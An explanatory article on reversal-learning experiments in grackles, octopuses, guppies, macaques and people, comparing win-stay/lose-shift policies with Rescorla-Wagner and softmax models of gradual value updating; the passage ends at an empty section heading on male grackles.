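# Reversal learning: measuring whether animals and artificial agents adapt when rewards change

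## What happens in a reversal-learning test?

Reversal learning tests how an animal, a person or an artificial agent adapts when the rewards for its choices change. The subject chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which brings better rewards. Once the subject prefers the better option, the experimenter swaps the rewards, usually without any signal, and watches how the choices change. Psychologists have run versions of the test since the early twentieth century. Izquierdo, Brigman and colleagues (2017), in *The neural basis of reversal learning*, count it among the most widely used tests of cognitive flexibility, the ability to change behaviour quickly when circumstances change. Clinical researchers have given it to people with schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and obsessive-compulsive disorder. More recently, computer scientists have given it to language models and to reinforcement-learning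 agents, which are programs that learn from reward by trial and error.

Nearly every agent that can learn the first preference will eventually learn the second, so researchers are mostly interested in how it changes from one to the other.

### One test from first trial to last

In *Behavioral flexibility is manipulable and it improves flexibility and innovativeness*, Logan, Lukas and colleagues (2023) ran the test on great-tailed grackles, a bird from Central America that has spread quickly across the United States. They first taught each bird to look for food in a yellow tube. Then they set out a light grey tube and a dark grey tube, with food in only one. After the bird picked a tube and found either food or nothing, the experimenter reset the table, keeping the food in the same shade of tube.

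At first, the researchers counted a choice when the bird's head crossed an invisible line on the table. But a bird could cross the line without seeing into the tube, so some choices taught it nothing, and learning looked slower than it was. The researchers later counted a choice only when the bird bent down to look into the tube.

The contingency is the rule that sets how likely each option is to give a reward. The agent learns the original contingency during acquisition, which lasts until the agent reaches criterion, the level of correct choice that the experimenter accepts as proof of learning. The grackles had to choose correctly on 17 of their last 20 trials. A bird picking tubes at random would have about a 1 in 800 chance of doing that well in a given set of 20 trials.

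In the reversal, the food moves to the other shade of tube and everything else stays the same. The bird goes to the tube that used to hold food, finds it empty, and may go back several times. Trials continue until the bird again gets 17 of the last 20 right, now by choosing the other shade. Lukas, McCune and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve their behavioral flexibility*, report a median of 75 trials to reach this criterion on the first reversal, among the birds that went on to do more reversals.

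In reinforcement learning, reward is the outcome the agent is supposed to want, such as food for a grackle, points or money for most human participants, or a number for a program. The value of an option is the agent's estimate of how much reward that option will bring. A policy is the agent's way of choosing, given its experience so far. In a reversal, the rewards change at once, but the agent's values and choices may take much longer to adjust.

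### How versions of the test differ

In the grackle test, one tube always holds food and the other never does. Researchers call a task like this deterministic, or 100/0. In a probabilistic task, both options are sometimes rewarded, but one more often than the other. In an 80/20 task, for example, choosing the better option brings a reward 80% of the time and choosing the worse one 20% of the time. If an option that used to be rewarded brings nothing, that proves the reward rule has changed in a 100/0 task, but it may just be bad luck in an 80/20 task. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, tests on people are almost always probabilistic, partly because people learn deterministic tasks so fast and partly because noisy rewards make simple strategies less useful. An experimenter can also increase the noise in steps. In *Separating Probability and Reversal Learning in a Novel Probabilistic Reversal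 Learning Task*, mice pressed levers rewarded at 80/20, and after the first reversal they moved on to 70/30 and then 60/40.

A test may include one reversal or many. In serial reversal, the experimenter swaps the contingencies back and forth. In practice, the number of reversals varies by species, with rodents often completing one, marmosets about four and macaques more than seven. Logan and colleagues planned to continue until each bird stopped improving, but a pilot bird named Fajita went through 38 reversals in two and a half months without levelling off. They instead set the stopping criterion at two consecutive reversals of 50 trials or fewer. An agent has no particular reason to expect the first swap, but by the fifth it has had ample opportunity to learn that swaps happen, and that when one option stops yielding rewards, the other has started.

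The trigger for the swap also varies, but it is often the agent's own performance. In *Domain-Specific Cognitive Impairment Reflects Prefrontal Dysfunction in Aged Common Marmosets*, the marmosets faced a new reversal each time they reached 90% correct, up to five reversals. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, the human participants needed only six correct choices in a row. Such a trigger is meant to ensure that the agent has formed a preference before the rewards are swapped, but six in a row is fairly weak evidence of one, since someone guessing between two options has a 1 in 64 chance of getting any given six right.

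The swap can instead follow a fixed schedule. In the midsession reversal task, one option is rewarded for the first 40 trials of every session and the other for the last 40. Pigeons seem to learn roughly when the swap is due, according to Soares, Pinto and Machado (2023) in *Giving time a chance in the midsession reversal task*. Most of their errors fall just before and after trial 40, so they start trying the second option before it is rewarded. Doubling the pause between trials made pigeons switch after about half as many trials, as one would expect if they were going by elapsed time. Halving the pause did not have the opposite effect, so they may not rely on timing alone. *Midsession Reversal Task with Variable Trial Spacings* notes that starlings also anticipate the swap, and that rats do so more rarely. This makes it hard to test whether an agent uses the outcomes of its choices, because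 an agent that has learned the schedule can switch at about the right moment without first missing a reward.

Experimenters can make it harder for the subject to learn when swaps will happen. In *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, Le, Yildirim and colleagues chose the length of each block (the run of trials between two swaps) at random between 15 and 25 trials. They also delayed the swap until the mouse had been at least 75% correct over the last 15 trials. A single reversal works as well, since there is no earlier swap in the session from which to learn the timing. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes such a test on Centaur, a language model trained on records of human choices in psychology experiments, with 80/20 rewards and one swap after trial 50.

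Finally, the options may differ in appearance, in location or in both. Le and colleagues' mice turned a wheel left or right, so they had to learn which movement was rewarded. The pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* chose between a blue and a yellow circle on a screen. If the experimenter shuffles the sides on which such circles appear, the bird can't rely on pecking one side and has to follow the colour. Learning from appearance alone can be much harder. In *Kea (Nestor notabilis) show flexibility and individuality in within-session reversal learning tasks*, kea (a New Zealand parrot) that could use both appearance and location chose correctly on about 90% of trials before the swap, against about 70% for kea that could use only appearance. An animal that looks inflexible after a reversal may simply have had trouble telling the options apart,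 which researchers can check by looking at its accuracy before the swap.

### Slow relearning and flexible switching

Suppose two agents have learned that the left lever always gives a reward and the right one never does, and the experimenter then switches which lever is rewarded. The first agent shows slow relearning. It keeps a value for each lever and adjusts it slightly after every outcome. Because the left lever's value starts high, it takes many unrewarded presses to lower it, and the agent moves to the right lever only as the two values meet and then cross. The second agent shows flexible switching, in which it treats one or two unrewarded presses as a sign that the rule has changed and goes straight to the other lever.

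Both agents will end up choosing the correct lever nearly every time, so both will meet a criterion of 17 correct choices out of 20. Accuracy late in the block reflects which lever an agent now prefers and how strongly, but not how that preference developed. The two agents can also make the same number of errors. An agent that keeps choosing the old lever for ten trials and then switches permanently makes ten errors. An agent whose accuracy climbs steadily from zero to 100% over twenty trials also makes ten errors on average.

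*Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared people and macaques on the same 100/0 task, and the results closely resemble the two patterns. People typically made one error after a swap and recovered at once, while macaques adjusted over several trials. After an unrewarded choice, people switched 96% of the time and macaques 71%. But the study had only three macaques, and its curves are averages over many reversals, which will also look gradual if abrupt switches come early on some reversals and late on others.

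Izquierdo and colleagues argue that the test measures more than inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual response. Researchers had for some time interpreted it that way. In Izquierdo and colleagues' account, an agent may use both what it learns from each reward and a belief, built up over earlier reversals, that the reward contingencies can change. Learning from each reward could on its own produce slow relearning, but an agent that believes swaps happen has a reason to switch early.

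### Win-stay/lose-shift as a yardstick

Judging how well an agent adapts to a reversal requires a baseline. The usual one is win-stay/lose-shift, a policy of repeating a choice that was rewarded and switching after one that was not. It requires only a memory of the last choice and its outcome, with no need to estimate the value of each option.

On a 100/0 task, no policy that relies on outcomes alone can do better than switching after an error and otherwise repeating the last choice. An agent that follows this rule makes one error after each swap and is then correct until the next. Le and colleagues used blocks of 15 to 25 trials and calculated that the rule would be correct on 93% of trials in the shortest blocks (14 of 15) and 96% in the longest (24 of 25). Their trained mice averaged about 62%, so the rule describes mouse behavior poorly even where it is optimal.

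With 80/20 rewards, the same rule does much worse. An agent on the better option wins with probability 0.8 and stays, while an agent on the worse option loses with probability 0.8 and switches. Either way, its next choice is the better option with probability 0.8. It therefore picks the better option on 80% of trials however long the block lasts, because it switches away from that option after every unlucky loss.

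The statistician Herbert Robbins had analysed this rule decades earlier. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined a gambler with two biased coins who earns a dollar for each head, keeps a coin after heads and changes it after tails. If the coins land heads with probabilities p and q, the gambler's long-run earnings per toss are

(p + q − 2pq) / (2 − p − q).

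For 0.8 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.68. Always tossing the better coin would earn 0.8, and choosing at random would earn 0.5. Robbins's coins never change their bias, so his formula covers the trials between reversals. The reversal itself reduces the agent's earnings very little. The agent chooses the better coin only 20% of the time on the first trial after a swap, but 80% of the time on the second. It recovers about as fast as any agent could, but it hasn't detected the reversal, because it responds the same way to every loss.

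With 80/20 rewards, an agent does better if it waits for more than one loss before switching. Even if it always chose the better option, it would lose about four times by chance in a block of 20 trials, while the options swap only once, at the end. An agent that switches only after two losses in a row stays on the better option for 30 trials on average and on the worse one for about 2.8, so it is on the better option 91% of the time. In the table, the 100/0 column covers whole blocks of 15 to 25 trials, and the 80/20 columns give long-run averages between reversals.

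| Policy | 100/0: correct choices | 80/20: better option chosen | 80/20: reward per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Switch after one loss | 93–96% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Switch after two losses in a row | 87–92% | 91% | 0.75 |
| Always know the better option | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |

The patient rule takes longer to abandon the wrong option after each swap, so its advantage shrinks as swaps become more frequent. How quickly an agent should react to a loss depends on how noisy the rewards are and how often they change.

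Sang and colleagues checked this by simulating a 75/25 task with rules that switch after one, two, three or four losses in a row. Switching after two losses earned the most. The 37 people who did the task chose the better option on 71.6% of trials, close to the 73.9% for that rule. They did slightly better than the rule just after a swap and worse in the last two trials before one, as expected if they switched a little too readily.

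## How well do animals reverse, and do they improve with practice?

Many animals can reverse a preference, but the first reversal often takes them longer than the original learning. In *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird*, Logan (2016) hid food in a gold tube and left a silver tube empty. Eight grackles from Santa Barbara, California, learned to choose gold in 20 to 40 trials. When Logan moved the food to the silver tube, seven of them took 70 to 130 trials to switch, and the eighth did not complete the reversal. One bird, Refresco, had tried silver once at the start and then chosen gold every time, but he still needed 70 trials to reverse his preference.

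### Reversing in one trial

Psychologists have asked since at least the 1950s whether practice closes this gap. In *One-trial discrimination reversal in the white rat* (1954), Dufort, Guttman and Kimble repeatedly swapped the rewarded side of a maze, and their rats eventually switched sides after only one error.

Harry Harlow had found something similar in monkeys a few years earlier, using new objects instead of reversals. He gave each monkey hundreds of problems, each with a different pair of objects, one of which hid food. The monkey had to guess on its first choice in each problem, so only the second choice onward could show learning. Monkeys new to the procedure got the second choice wrong about half the time. After a few hundred problems, they got it wrong 10% of the time or less. They could not have improved by remembering which objects had hidden food, because the objects kept changing.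 Harlow called this acquired ability a learning set and described the monkeys as learning to learn.

Later researchers applied the same idea to serial reversal. *Well-developed spatial reversal learning abilities in harbor seals (Phoca vitulina)* defines one-trial learning as making a single error after a reversal and no further errors. On this view, an animal that does this has probably learned a rule, such as win-stay/lose-shift, that saves it from having to learn each reversal afresh.

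### Comparing species

In *The Evolution of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 1965), the psychologist M. E. Bitterman argued that the intelligence of animals from fish to monkeys differs in kind, not only in degree. Serial reversal was one of his main tests. His rats made fewer errors as the reversals went on, but his fish did not. Turtles improved when they had to choose by position, but not by appearance.

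Nicholas Mackintosh, who also compared rats, birds and fish, thought a difference of degree might be enough to explain the results. In the theory he developed with Stuart Sutherland, an animal learns which feature to attend to, such as colour or position, as well as which colour or position is rewarded. An animal that keeps attending to colour through a reversal only has to switch to the other colour, while one whose attention drifts to position first has to learn to attend to colour again.

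*Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* (Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Mackintosh and Mackintosh trained some octopuses well past criterion on a choice between a black and a white rectangle. These octopuses then reversed faster than the others, which is odd if reversing only means wearing down the old preference. But the extra training helped only when the rectangles also differed in some irrelevant way, such as orientation, so that the octopuses had something to learn to ignore.

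The results of serial reversal tests in octopuses can also depend on the procedure. In one early experiment, Mackintosh gave electric shocks for wrong attacks and, after each swap, some practice with the newly correct shape alone. The octopuses took longer on later reversals than on earlier ones. Young swapped the rewards every day, whether or not the animals had learned, and their error rate also rose, though they attacked less and less often. Mackintosh and Mackintosh then ran ten octopuses through 7 to 14 reversals without shocks or extra practice, and errors fell. The same species would count as fish-like in the first two experiments and rat-like in the third.

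Bublitz and colleagues tried again with four octopuses. They showed the shapes on a monitor, hid the experimenter behind a curtain and used only food as an incentive. One animal completed four reversals:

| Phase | Trials to criterion | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original learning | 80 | 21 |
| Reversal 1 | 580 | 305 |
| Reversal 2 | 260 | 93 |
| Reversal 3 | 220 | 90 |
| Reversal 4 | 120 | 28 |

This octopus clearly improved, although it was still far from one-trial learning. When training stopped, it had spent 259 trials on a fifth reversal without reaching criterion, so its improvement may not have lasted. The other three did worse. One completed a single reversal and failed the next. Another learned its original preference in 60 trials, then failed to reverse it in 1,463.

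According to Bublitz and colleagues, experimenters have found improvement with practice in rats, pigeons, lizards, bumblebees and isopods (crustaceans that include woodlice), but not in honey bees or crayfish. This pattern does not match any obvious ranking of species by intelligence.

### Why the rankings are hard to trust

An animal may reverse slowly because it has trouble telling the options apart, or because it loses interest once its choices are no longer rewarded. Logan and colleagues ran into the first problem when they gave four of their grackles the reversal test on a touchscreen, with a white pentagon and a white diamond in place of the tubes. The birds needed hundreds more trials to form each preference than they had with tubes, and the researchers dropped the touchscreen test. Comparing the touchscreen grackles with some other bird tested on real objects would have been badly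 misleading.

Small samples are another problem. Erdsack, Dehnhardt and Hanke (2022) tested four seals in *Serial visual reversal learning in harbor seals (Phoca vitulina)* and found marked differences between them. With so few animals, the species average depends heavily on which individuals took part.

One remedy is to compare each animal's reversal with its own original learning. Logan did this for the Santa Barbara grackles by subtracting the number of trials each bird took to learn from the number it took to reverse. An older measure, the reversal index, also expressed the difficulty of the reversal relative to the original task. Warren (1967), in *An assessment of the reversal index*, checked it against results from cats and rhesus monkeys. The index did not vary systematically with species, age, earlier testing or the difficulty of the task. When the same animals were tested in two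 different apparatuses, their scores were uncorrelated, although a measure of an animal's capacity to learn should give similar results in both.

Duane Rumbaugh, who studied learning in primates, proposed a different correction around 1970. Two animals that have both reached a strict criterion may still differ greatly in how well they learned the task, since one may have reached it easily and the other barely. Rumbaugh therefore trained each animal to a set level of accuracy, usually 67% or 84% correct, and then reversed the rewards. His transfer index is the percentage of correct choices over roughly the next ten trials, divided by the percentage before the reversal. An animal that falls from 84% to 42% scores 0.5.

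Rumbaugh also used the two levels of training to test whether learning the first task better helps or hurts reversal. Great apes tended to reverse better after the longer training, while prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) tended to reverse worse. This comparison is more informative than a count of trials because it shows whether extra training helps or hurts within each species. But the index does not correct for an animal that gives up after a few unrewarded choices. It also summarizes performance as a single percentage, so an animal that persists with the old choice for six trials and then switches for good gets about the same score as one that wavers throughout.

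Comparisons are also fairer when they use closely related species and more than one task. *Serial reversal learning and the evolution of behavioral flexibility in three species* (Bond, Kamil and Balda, 2007) compared pinyon jays, Clark's nutcrackers and western scrub jays, all members of the crow family. Pinyon jays live in large social groups. Nutcrackers are more solitary and have a specialised memory for places, while scrub jays are generalists. Pinyon jays made the fewest errors after reversals, whether the birds chose by colour or by position. The species did not differ in this way in their original learning, so an easier first task cannot explain the result.

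Bond and colleagues suggest that social life may have favoured flexibility. This is only a reasonable guess, because pinyon jays were the one highly social species of the three and differ from the other two in many other ways. The evidence that pinyon jays reverse better is stronger than the evidence about why, particularly as nutcrackers did not perform best even on the spatial task.

### The grackle experiment

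Comparisons between species don't show how much an individual animal can change with practice. To test this, Logan and colleagues caught wild grackles in Tempe, Arizona, and randomly assigned them to serial reversals or a control group. Eight trained birds and eleven controls finished, and Lukas and colleagues later analyzed these 19 birds.

All 19 birds learned to choose one shade of grey tube and then went through one reversal, each time to the criterion of 17 correct choices out of 20. The trained birds then did more reversals until they completed two in a row in 50 trials or fewer. The controls instead chose between two yellow tubes that both held food, for roughly as many trials as the trained birds spent on their extra reversals. Both groups therefore had similar practice at looking into tubes and dealing with people, but only the trained birds had further practice at finding that the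 food had moved.

The two groups performed similarly on the first reversal, with a median of 75 trials for trained birds and 70 for controls. After six to eight reversals, the trained birds' median had fallen to 40.

Part of that fall follows from the design. A bird finished training only by completing two fast reversals, so the final scores were bound to be low. Logan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their analysis of the trend across reversals also includes a ninth bird, Memela, who never met the stopping rule. With her included, the birds still needed fewer trials in later reversals. But the effect of practice would be easier to judge if every bird had done the same number of reversals.

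Accuracy just after the swap shows more clearly what changed. On their first reversal, grackles chose the newly rewarded tube in 25% of the first 20 trials. On their last reversal, the trained birds chose it in 35%, or about 7 of the first 20, and a typical bird then got at least 17 of the next 20 right. A bird using win-stay/lose-shift would have got 19 of the first 20 right.

Logan and colleagues predicted that the birds would move towards learning each reversal in one trial, but none did. They classed every trained bird as gradual in every reversal, but that category covered anything short of one-trial learning. It would have included a bird that persisted for 15 trials and then switched abruptly. The classification therefore rules out one-trial reversal but doesn't show that the birds relearned slowly.

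The trained grackles' final scores were also within the range that control birds showed on their only reversal, so some birds were already that quick without practice. Lukas and colleagues conclude that training moved the birds only within the natural range of the population. The training also seems to have affected how the birds later handled puzzle boxes.

### People and macaques

People come much closer to the one-trial ideal than macaques do. In the 100/0 comparison by Sang and colleagues, the 32 people switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and the three macaques after 71%. After the first missed reward, people made further errors at a rate of 1.7%, compared with 10.5% for the macaques.

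The macaques were well practiced, with 207 sessions in the data, or 69 per animal on average, compared with one per person. But human adults have spent years playing games and following instructions, and may well expect a simple task to contain a trick. The number of laboratory sessions is therefore a poor measure of each species' relevant experience.

The 71% figure is also consistent with more than one explanation for the macaques' gradual recovery after a swap. Suppose a monkey had no learned values that fell gradually with each unrewarded choice, and instead left an unrewarded option with a fixed probability of 0.71. It would repeat its first error 29% of the time, make a third error in a row 8% of the time, and a fourth 2% of the time. Averaged over many reversals, this would look like a smooth recovery over several trials, even though every switch was abrupt.

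Sang and colleagues also scanned the brains of both species. They trained a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) to predict, from the macaques' brain activity, which choice the best policy would make. It was right 86% of the time, against about 63% expected by chance. At most points close to a swap, it identified the best choice more often than the macaques made it. So the macaques' brains may have carried information that their behaviour did not reflect. But a classifier trained on the correct answers can pick up signals that the animal never uses.

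### When practice does not help

Boussard, Buechel and colleagues gave 96 female guppies ten reversals (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, 2020). Half came from lines bred for large brains and half from lines bred for small ones. Each fish had to push aside a red or a yellow disc to reach food. On the last day of original learning, the two groups chose correctly on 98% and 93% of trials. On the last day of the tenth reversal, they did so on 68% and 63%.

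The procedure may have contributed to this decline. The experimenters swapped the rewards after every 30 trials, whether or not the fish had learned, much as Young had done with octopuses. A fish that had only half learned one reversal had to start on the next. Wrong choices also had little consequence, because the fish could still go to the correct disc afterwards, and if it had not done so within 15 minutes, the experimenter moved the disc partly out of the way. The guppies may have been unable to learn that the rewards kept swapping, or may have had little reason to learn it.

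Primates do not always improve either. In the marmoset study, young animals performed about equally well across five reversals, while animals aged seven or older got worse.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see improvement where there is none. In *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi*, the average number of sessions per reversal fell over the experiment, but each monkey had only 80 sessions in total. All twelve contributed to the early averages, nine finished a second reversal, six a third, two a fourth and one a fifth. Slow monkeys ran out of sessions before reaching the later reversals, so the average could have fallen even if no individual had improved. Comparing early and late reversals within the same monkeys would avoid this problem.

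### What changes with practice

An animal that learned the same way in every block, and always started from the same preference, would make roughly the same number of errors after each swap. Delos Reyes, Lyons Keenan and Zachreson (2024), in *An agent-based model of behaviour change calibrated to reversal learning data*, simulated the guppies with a model that had one fixed setting for how long memories last and another for how strongly they affect choice. The model could not reproduce the decline in errors over ten reversals until the researchers added a third setting that changed performance from one reversal to the next. Researchers have suggested several explanations for what changes as animals improve.

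Practised animals may learn more from each outcome. Lukas and colleagues fitted a learning model to the grackles' choices and estimated that their learning rate more than doubled during training. This would explain how the birds could become faster at reversing while still making many errors after each swap. But a higher learning rate is not enough to explain one-trial reversal. After a swap, a bird that remembers only what it last found in each tube would have no reason to prefer either, because it has just found the old tube empty and the other was empty when it last looked there. To go straight to the other tube, it must also know that when the food is no longer in one tube, it is in the other.

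A learned win-stay/lose-shift rule would supply that step. The rule does not depend on particular colours or places, so it should also carry over to new tasks. Bond and colleagues found such transfer between the colour and spatial tasks in all three of their species, and took this as a sign of a general strategy. A preference for blue cannot help a bird choose between left and right, but a general increase in learning speed could, so transfer alone does not prove that the birds had learned a rule. The trained grackles made many errors after each swap, which is evidence against their having learned one.

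The rule fits people very well on the 100/0 task but not on the 75/25 task, where their results were close to those of switching after two losses. People seem to give a loss more or less weight depending on how reliable the rewards are.

Animals may also make fewer errors because less of the old preference carries over into the new block. An animal that remembers perfectly which option was rewarded will get the first trial after an unannounced swap wrong, while one that has forgotten will get it right half the time. For example, the guppies' accuracy on the first trial of each reversal rose over the ten reversals, even as their learning got worse. Boussard and colleagues attribute the rise to the weaker preferences the fish had formed by the end of each block.

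Large-brained guppies made more first-trial errors than small-brained ones, although both groups had performed similarly at the end of the previous block. The large-brained fish apparently remembered more after the two-day break before each swap. Benedict and colleagues (2023) note a similar pattern in other studies, where animals with better memories often do worse on tests of flexibility. A low error count can therefore reflect a poor memory. Researchers can check for this by analysing the first trial after the swap separately from the trials after the first missed reward. Forgetting raises accuracy on the first trial, but the animal has no feedback about the swap yet, so better use of feedback can only show on later trials.

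Finally, animals may learn to expect reversals, as pigeons do in the midsession task. But *Reversal Learning in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) and Pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that pigeons keep choosing the old option after the swap, so they make poor use of the missed reward, which would show them exactly when the swap happened. It would be more useful for an animal to learn that a swap can happen at any time, and so to give a missed reward more weight than it did on its first reversal. Bond and colleagues found the pinyon jays' advantage mainly in the first session after each swap, which is consistent with their having learned this, but a weaker memory of the previous block could produce the same pattern. In a 100/0 task, an animal with this expectation may behave exactly like one that follows win-stay/lose-shift. Noisy rewards can separate the two, because win-stay/lose-shift requires a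 switch after every loss, while an animal that expects only occasional swaps has reason to wait for more evidence.

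## How does gradual value updating account for a reversal?

The most common models of reversal learning describe slow relearning mathematically, without representing the swap itself. Two parameters determine how slow the relearning is.

### The value update and the choice rule

The update is usually traced to the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published a model of conditioning in 1972. After each choice, the value of the chosen option changes like this:

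new value = old value + α(reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent got and what it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that error added to the value. Suppose food counts as 1 and an empty tube as 0. With α at 0.1, an option worth 0.5 rises to 0.55 after food and falls to 0.45 after an empty tube. The option the agent did not choose keeps its value.

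Computer scientists call nearly the same rule Q-learning. Full Q-learning also counts the rewards that a choice may lead to later, but in a two-option test every choice leads back to the same two options, so researchers usually leave that part out.

Each new choice of an option reduces the weight of its earlier outcomes by the same proportion. An outcome loses half its weight after about 23 more choices of the same option when α is 0.03, and after about ten when α is 0.07.

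A second rule, called softmax, turns values into choices. For two options, the probability of choosing the new one is

P(new) = exp(β·V_new) / [exp(β·V_new) + exp(β·V_old)]

where V is the value of each option and β is the choice sensitivity. Only the difference between the values matters. If one option is worth 0.2 more than the other, an agent with β at 4.2 chooses it 70% of the time and an agent with β at 20 chooses it 98% of the time. With β at zero, the agent ignores the values and chooses at random.

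Researchers can't observe an animal's values directly, so they look for the α and β that would have made its actual choices most probable. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, show that this problem is not convex, so a search that improves its answer step by step can get stuck on one that isn't the best. They solve an easier problem, in which the weight of past rewards has to shrink with age, but not necessarily at a constant rate. In their tests, this did about as well as existing methods and took much less computing time.

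### A reversal, trial by trial

Lukas and colleagues assume that once a grackle has learned to find food in the dark tube, it values that tube at 0.7 and the other option at 0.1. Birds without reversal training had an average α of 0.03 and β of 4.2 (φ and λ in their notation).

The experimenter now moves the food to the light tube. The tubes' values differ by 0.6, so the chance that the bird tries the light tube on the next trial is 1/(1 + exp(4.2 × 0.6)), or about 0.07. It will probably go to the dark tube and find nothing. That lowers the dark tube's value by 3%, from 0.7 to 0.679, and raises the chance of trying the light tube on the following trial to only 0.08. If the bird kept going to the dark tube, the tube's value would take about 64 empty visits to fall to 0.1.

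In practice, it will sometimes try the light tube, and it has to, since the light tube's value cannot grow until the bird finds food there. The average course of the reversal follows from the two rules. On any trial, the bird chooses the new option with probability P, and its value then rises by α(1 − V_new). Otherwise the bird chooses the old option, whose value falls by α·V_old. The expected changes are therefore

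change in V_new = αP(1 − V_new)

change in V_old = −α(1 − P)V_old

Lukas and colleagues use the same approach, but their equation for the old option appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it would raise the empty tube's value from 0.7 to about 1.35 on the first trial.

Applying these changes repeatedly, and recalculating P each time, gives an approximate learning curve. The two values meet at about 0.31 after about 36 trials, when the bird has chosen the old tube about 27 times and the new one about 9 times. The bird reaches 85% correct, the rate required by the 17-out-of-20 criterion, after about 67 trials.

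After serial reversal training, the average α was 0.07 and the average β was 3.2. With these values, the chance of trying the new tube on the first trial is 0.13, and 27 empty visits would bring the old tube's value down to 0.1. The table compares these two fits with three other combinations, all starting from values of 0.7 and 0.1.

| α | β | Chance of trying the new option at once | Trials until the values meet | Trials until 85% correct |
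|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (before training) | 4.2 | 7% | 36 | 67 |
| 0.07 (after training) | 3.2 | 13% | 15 | 35 |
| 0.07 | 4.2 | 7% | 15 | 29 |
| 0.03 | 3.2 | 13% | 34 | 82 |
| 0.03 | 6.0 | 3% | 38 | 57 |

The two fitted rows are reasonably close to the results from real birds, whose median fell from 75 trials to 40. The model is less accurate at the start of the first reversal, where it predicts about 16% correct choices in the first 20 trials, compared with the grackles' 25%. For the last reversal it predicts 36%, compared with 35% for the trained birds. Some of the early mismatch may come from using average parameters for birds that varied widely, with α from 0.01 to 0.10.

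How soon the values meet depends almost entirely on α. A lower β makes the bird try the new tube sooner, but at first this hardly matters, because visiting either tube narrows the gap by a similar amount. With α at 0.03, an empty visit to the old tube lowers its value by 0.021, and finding food in the new one raises its value by 0.027.

Sensitivity (β) matters more once the values have crossed. To choose correctly 85% of the time, a bird with a β of 3.2 needs a difference of 0.54 between the values, while a bird with a β of 6 needs only 0.29. A high β therefore helps a bird meet a strict criterion, but doesn't make it give up the old option earlier.

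### What training changed

Lukas and colleagues had predicted that training would raise α and lower β. Rewards in the grackle test are deterministic, so learning a lot from one empty tube is useful. Because the food also moves often, they expected birds to benefit from continuing to check the other tube.

Both parameters moved in the predicted direction, with β falling by about a quarter (a third, according to the paper's abstract). But only α was clearly related to performance. Across all 19 birds, a bird whose α was 0.01 higher needed about ten fewer trials on its first reversal, while β did not predict the number of trials. Among the eight trained birds, those whose α rose most also improved most, but there was no such pattern for changes in β.

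The rise in α probably made the birds faster. It's less clear that the fall in β helped them. According to the table, a bird with an α of 0.07 would reach 85% correct after 29 trials if its β had stayed at 4.2, compared with 35 trials at 3.2. The lower β does bring more correct choices early on, but less than one extra in the first 20 trials. Lukas and colleagues also calculated that a bird needed an α of at least 0.04 to pass within 50 trials, but with a high enough α, its β could be anywhere from 2.4 to almost 10.

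α increased the most in birds that had a low α before training, and they ended up close to the others. Training may help slow learners most. The pattern could also be regression to the mean, since a bird whose first estimate was too low by chance would tend to show a large increase later. Eight birds are too few to rule that out.

The trained birds ended up with different combinations of α and β. Burrito finished with an α of 0.08 and a β of 2.1, Habanero with 0.06 and 4.8. In the model, Burrito has a 22% chance of trying the new tube on the first trial after a swap, but could never exceed 89% correct, even with a value of 1 for the rewarded tube and 0 for the empty one. Habanero has only a 5% chance at first but could reach 99%. Their observed choices followed this pattern. Burrito improved early but kept checking the empty tube, while Habanero began improving later and then rarely went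 back. Coulon (2024) notes in *Changes in behavioral flexibility to cope with environment instability*, a published recommendation of the study, that such combinations compensate for each other and lead to the same final performance.

The model produces both Habanero's and Burrito's curves by gradual updating, even though Habanero's is S-shaped and looks more like a sudden switch. Habanero has the lower learning rate, so a fairly steep curve can come from small changes in value combined with a high sensitivity to them.

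### Why the data must span a reversal

A fitting method can return precise but wrong parameter estimates. Researchers can check for this with parameter recovery, in which they simulate agents with known parameters, fit the model to the agents' choices, and compare the estimates with the known values.

Lukas and colleagues simulated 640 birds from 32 populations with different average values of α and β. Each bird learned one preference and then reversed it, and 626 of them reached criterion in both phases within the 300-trial limit. When the researchers fitted the model to acquisition or reversal alone, they underestimated α and overestimated β. The two estimates were also strongly correlated, although the simulation had assigned the parameters independently. When they fitted the model to both phases together, the estimates closely matched the true values. The slope relating estimated to true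 values was 0.96 for α and 0.98 for β, where 1 would be perfect.

The learning rate α and the choice sensitivity β can partly substitute for each other because choices depend on β multiplied by the values. While a value is still low, each reward raises this product by roughly α × β, so an agent that learns slowly but responds strongly to small differences in value can look like one that learns faster and responds less.

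For example, suppose one agent has α = 0.03 and β = 4.2, and another has α = 0.01 and β = 12.6. Both start with a value of 0.1 for each option. After 20 rewarded choices of the same option, the first agent would choose it again 85% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Ordinary noise in the choices would make the two hard to tell apart. But if the option stops being rewarded after 36 rewarded choices, the first agent needs about 64 unrewarded choices to bring its value back to 0.1, and the second needs about 131. Changing β would not remove this difference, because each unrewarded choice lowers the option's value by a fraction α, whatever β is.

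A reversal alone is also not enough, probably because the researcher then has to assume how strong the preference was at the start. Lukas and colleagues write that different combinations "lead to different assumptions" about behaviour right after the swap, and deciding between them requires choices from before and after it. Their grackle estimates use both. The early ones combine acquisition with the first reversal, and the late ones combine the last two reversals.

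The test still has two limits. The simulated birds had α values of at most 0.05, below the trained grackles' average of 0.07. Their choices were also generated by the model itself, so good recovery shows that the method can find α and β if birds learn this way, but real birds may learn differently. For instance, if a trained grackle had come to expect swaps, a model that leaves out this expectation could fit its faster reversals only with a higher α or a different β.

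### Faster reversal in male grackles

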